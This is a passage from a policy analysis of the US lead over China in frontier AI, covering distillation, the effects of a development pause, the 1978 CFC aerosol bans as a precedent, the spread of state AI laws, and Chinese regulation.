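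Release dates probably understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the estimate to account for this, a figure based on the author's own judgement.

Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3%. These percentages are differences in test scores, which shrink when both countries' models approach full marks, even if one country got there much earlier. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that leads soon vanish, based on a fall from nine to two percent in 13 months. Measured in months, the American lead has lasted much longer than that fall suggests.

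The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between the US and China, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. A government can use the open–closed gap to estimate how soon anyone with enough chips could run a capability, and the gap between countries to estimate how soon a rival could push the frontier further. When the best open model is Chinese, the US–China gap can't be larger than the open–closed gap on the same index. The US lead may therefore have been shorter in 2026 than the older seven-month average.

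### What followers take from the leader

A gap that stays at seven months means Chinese developers are advancing about as fast as American ones, so s is close to 1. But they have an American frontier to follow, and nobody has observed how fast they would advance without one.

Rivals abroad can follow through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model learned from 800,000 examples written by the company's most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

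ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Followers also read about promising methods, steal secrets, and buy specialised training data after its price has fallen. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated the effect of distillation by starting from the gap in computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

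Saif Khan told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate agrees with IFP's, but he has written for IFP, so the two may not be independent. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much computing is worth one to two years. That range is consistent with a 13-month lead but far too broad to confirm it.

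Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to a House committee that distillation can improve models only so much and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Chinese developers have made real innovations, such as DeepSeek's more efficient version of attention, a basic part of language models. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, also attributes the small gap partly to Chinese talent and loopholes in chip controls.

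These estimates suggest that if American companies stopped development, Chinese developers might catch up in about seven months, because they could still copy everything already released. If they could copy nothing and had to rely on their own computing power, they might need about 13 months, so a 12-month stop would end just before they caught up. The 13-month estimate assumes that their computing power keeps growing as before. Epoch AI finds that Chinese chips are improving but still behind, and that Huawei's network for connecting them has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

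Copying is also more useful for catching up than for overtaking. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites one Chinese report that he believed distillation could close the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader, and another report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. A rival that caught up seven months into a 12-month stop might then slow to half its previous pace and finish two and a half months ahead instead of five.

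American companies are making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. ChinaTalk points out that when an agent edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, its actions remain visible, so rivals can still learn from its coding. If the defences hold and Chinese models fall further behind during 2027, that will be much better evidence of their dependence on American models than any estimate so far.

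American companies could also keep new models private for longer. If they held each one back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the American lead and perhaps widen it. *America First* suggests that coordination among American companies might therefore slow the progress of publicly available AI everywhere, though it calls this speculation. However, delaying releases doesn't slow internal development, so it doesn't reduce the risks of models that companies use only internally.

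### The aerosol bans of 1978

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols from 1978, and Sweden, Canada and Norway adopted bans over the next few years. The European Community only limited production capacity and called for a 30% cut in aerosol use.

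According to chemical industry figures, world production of the two main CFCs fell from about 810,000 tonnes in 1974 to 600,000 in 1982. Much of this fall came before the American ban took effect, because consumers had already started to avoid aerosols. Production recovered to about 800,000 tonnes by 1987. The American share fell from nearly half in 1974 to under a third in 1985, while European producers expanded their exports.

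Most of this probably wasn't leakage, although it looks like it. American companies replaced CFCs in spray cans with other gases and with pumps, so customers didn't need foreign CFCs. The later growth came largely from refrigeration, foam and cleaning fluids, which the bans didn't cover, and it happened in the United States too. The bans reduced CFC use in aerosols, but growth in other uses offset this reduction.

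Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nine years after the American ban began. It committed industrial countries to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned this into a phase-out. The bans may have helped by showing that manufacturers could replace CFCs cheaply in one large use. American producers also wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits. But we can't credit the agreement to the bans alone, because British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which made the danger much harder to dismiss.

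The threat of new rules also affected research on substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back this research around 1980, when further American regulation began to look unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again.

The CFC case gives some reason to expect other countries to follow eventually, but that took nine years, more than 15 times the seven-month American lead in AI. Aerosol makers could also keep selling deodorant after giving up CFCs, while a country that stops frontier training has no easy substitute for a more capable model.

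### From California to New York and Illinois

Frontier AI laws have spread much faster between American states. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law, which they did in March 2026.

New York adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and its requirement that they publish a safety framework. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York also created an office to oversee developers, but it did not copy California's whistleblower protections.

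The rewrite weakened New York's law in other ways. It removed the legislature's ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it lowered the highest fine from $30 million, for repeated violations, to $3 million. Illinois then adopted a law with the same core requirements.

Three states had similar laws within about a year. But these laws are cheap to obey and mostly cover the same few companies, which would rather follow one set of rules than three. None of this applies to a ban on training that the United States might hope China would copy. New York's experience also shows that copying can weaken a stricter proposal to match a milder law.

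### What China already restricts

China's government does restrict its own AI companies. The 2023 rules that delayed Baidu's chatbot require a security assessment for any public generative AI service that could influence opinion, which shows that Beijing will sometimes put control ahead of speed. It also banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, even though China had much of the world's mining and other countries gained from the ban.

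However, China's 2023 rules mainly concern the content that models produce for the public. They exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer can train as large a model as its chips allow. China has no known limit on training that would restrain its developers if American developers had to stop.

If the United States stopped developing AI, Beijing may not make a special effort to exploit it. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the idea of a race oversimplifies two different strategies. Chinese policymakers have reasons to concentrate on making their own chips and lowering costs, and China leads in physical AI, such as robots. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese plan to accept a lag in models for about ten years while catching up on chips and using AI widely in industry. With these priorities, Beijing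 would probably welcome an American stop but might not change its own spending much. Its priorities could change, though, if overtaking the United States suddenly looked possible.

Open release is a more immediate problem. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* reports that Xi Jinping presented China as the world's benefactor of open-source AI at a conference in July 2026, just as Moonshot released K3. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether Beijing has any way to catch a dangerous model before its developer publishes the weights. Its scenarios for Chinese policy range from letting companies release what they like to full nationalisation. If Chinese developers caught up during an American stop and published their models, the capability would reach every other country.

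### Whether the United States needs a lead before it regulates

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead, so he wants to make that lead as large as possible. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend the lead, to give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, drew a different conclusion from a lead of six to nine months. He said that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and has argued against excessive regulation.

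The race model gives Amodei some support. When teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that is further ahead can be safer and still win. But this helps only if the leader uses its advantage for safety, and Sacks's argument gives it no reason to. Measures that widen the lead may also make the two governments more hostile to each other, and in the model, greater enmity always increases the risk.

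In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, thinks Americans keep finding new reasons to feel threatened even though Chinese models remain months behind. Some point to China's electricity supply, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Others point to researchers returning to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

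ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China, because Chinese progress depends so much on American progress. It expects limits on American companies' computing to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Astral Codex Ten thinks safety rules affect the race too little to matter.

How much the lead matters depends on how much the rule slows development. Suppose China is seven months behind and advances at the pace American developers kept before the rule. A reporting duty that slowed American developers by 1% would take 700 months, or about 58 years, to use up the lead. A testing requirement that slowed them by 5% would take almost 12 years. A complete stop would use it up in seven months. Amodei's limit therefore seriously constrains a long stop, but it is no reason to delay rules like those California, New York and Illinois have passed.
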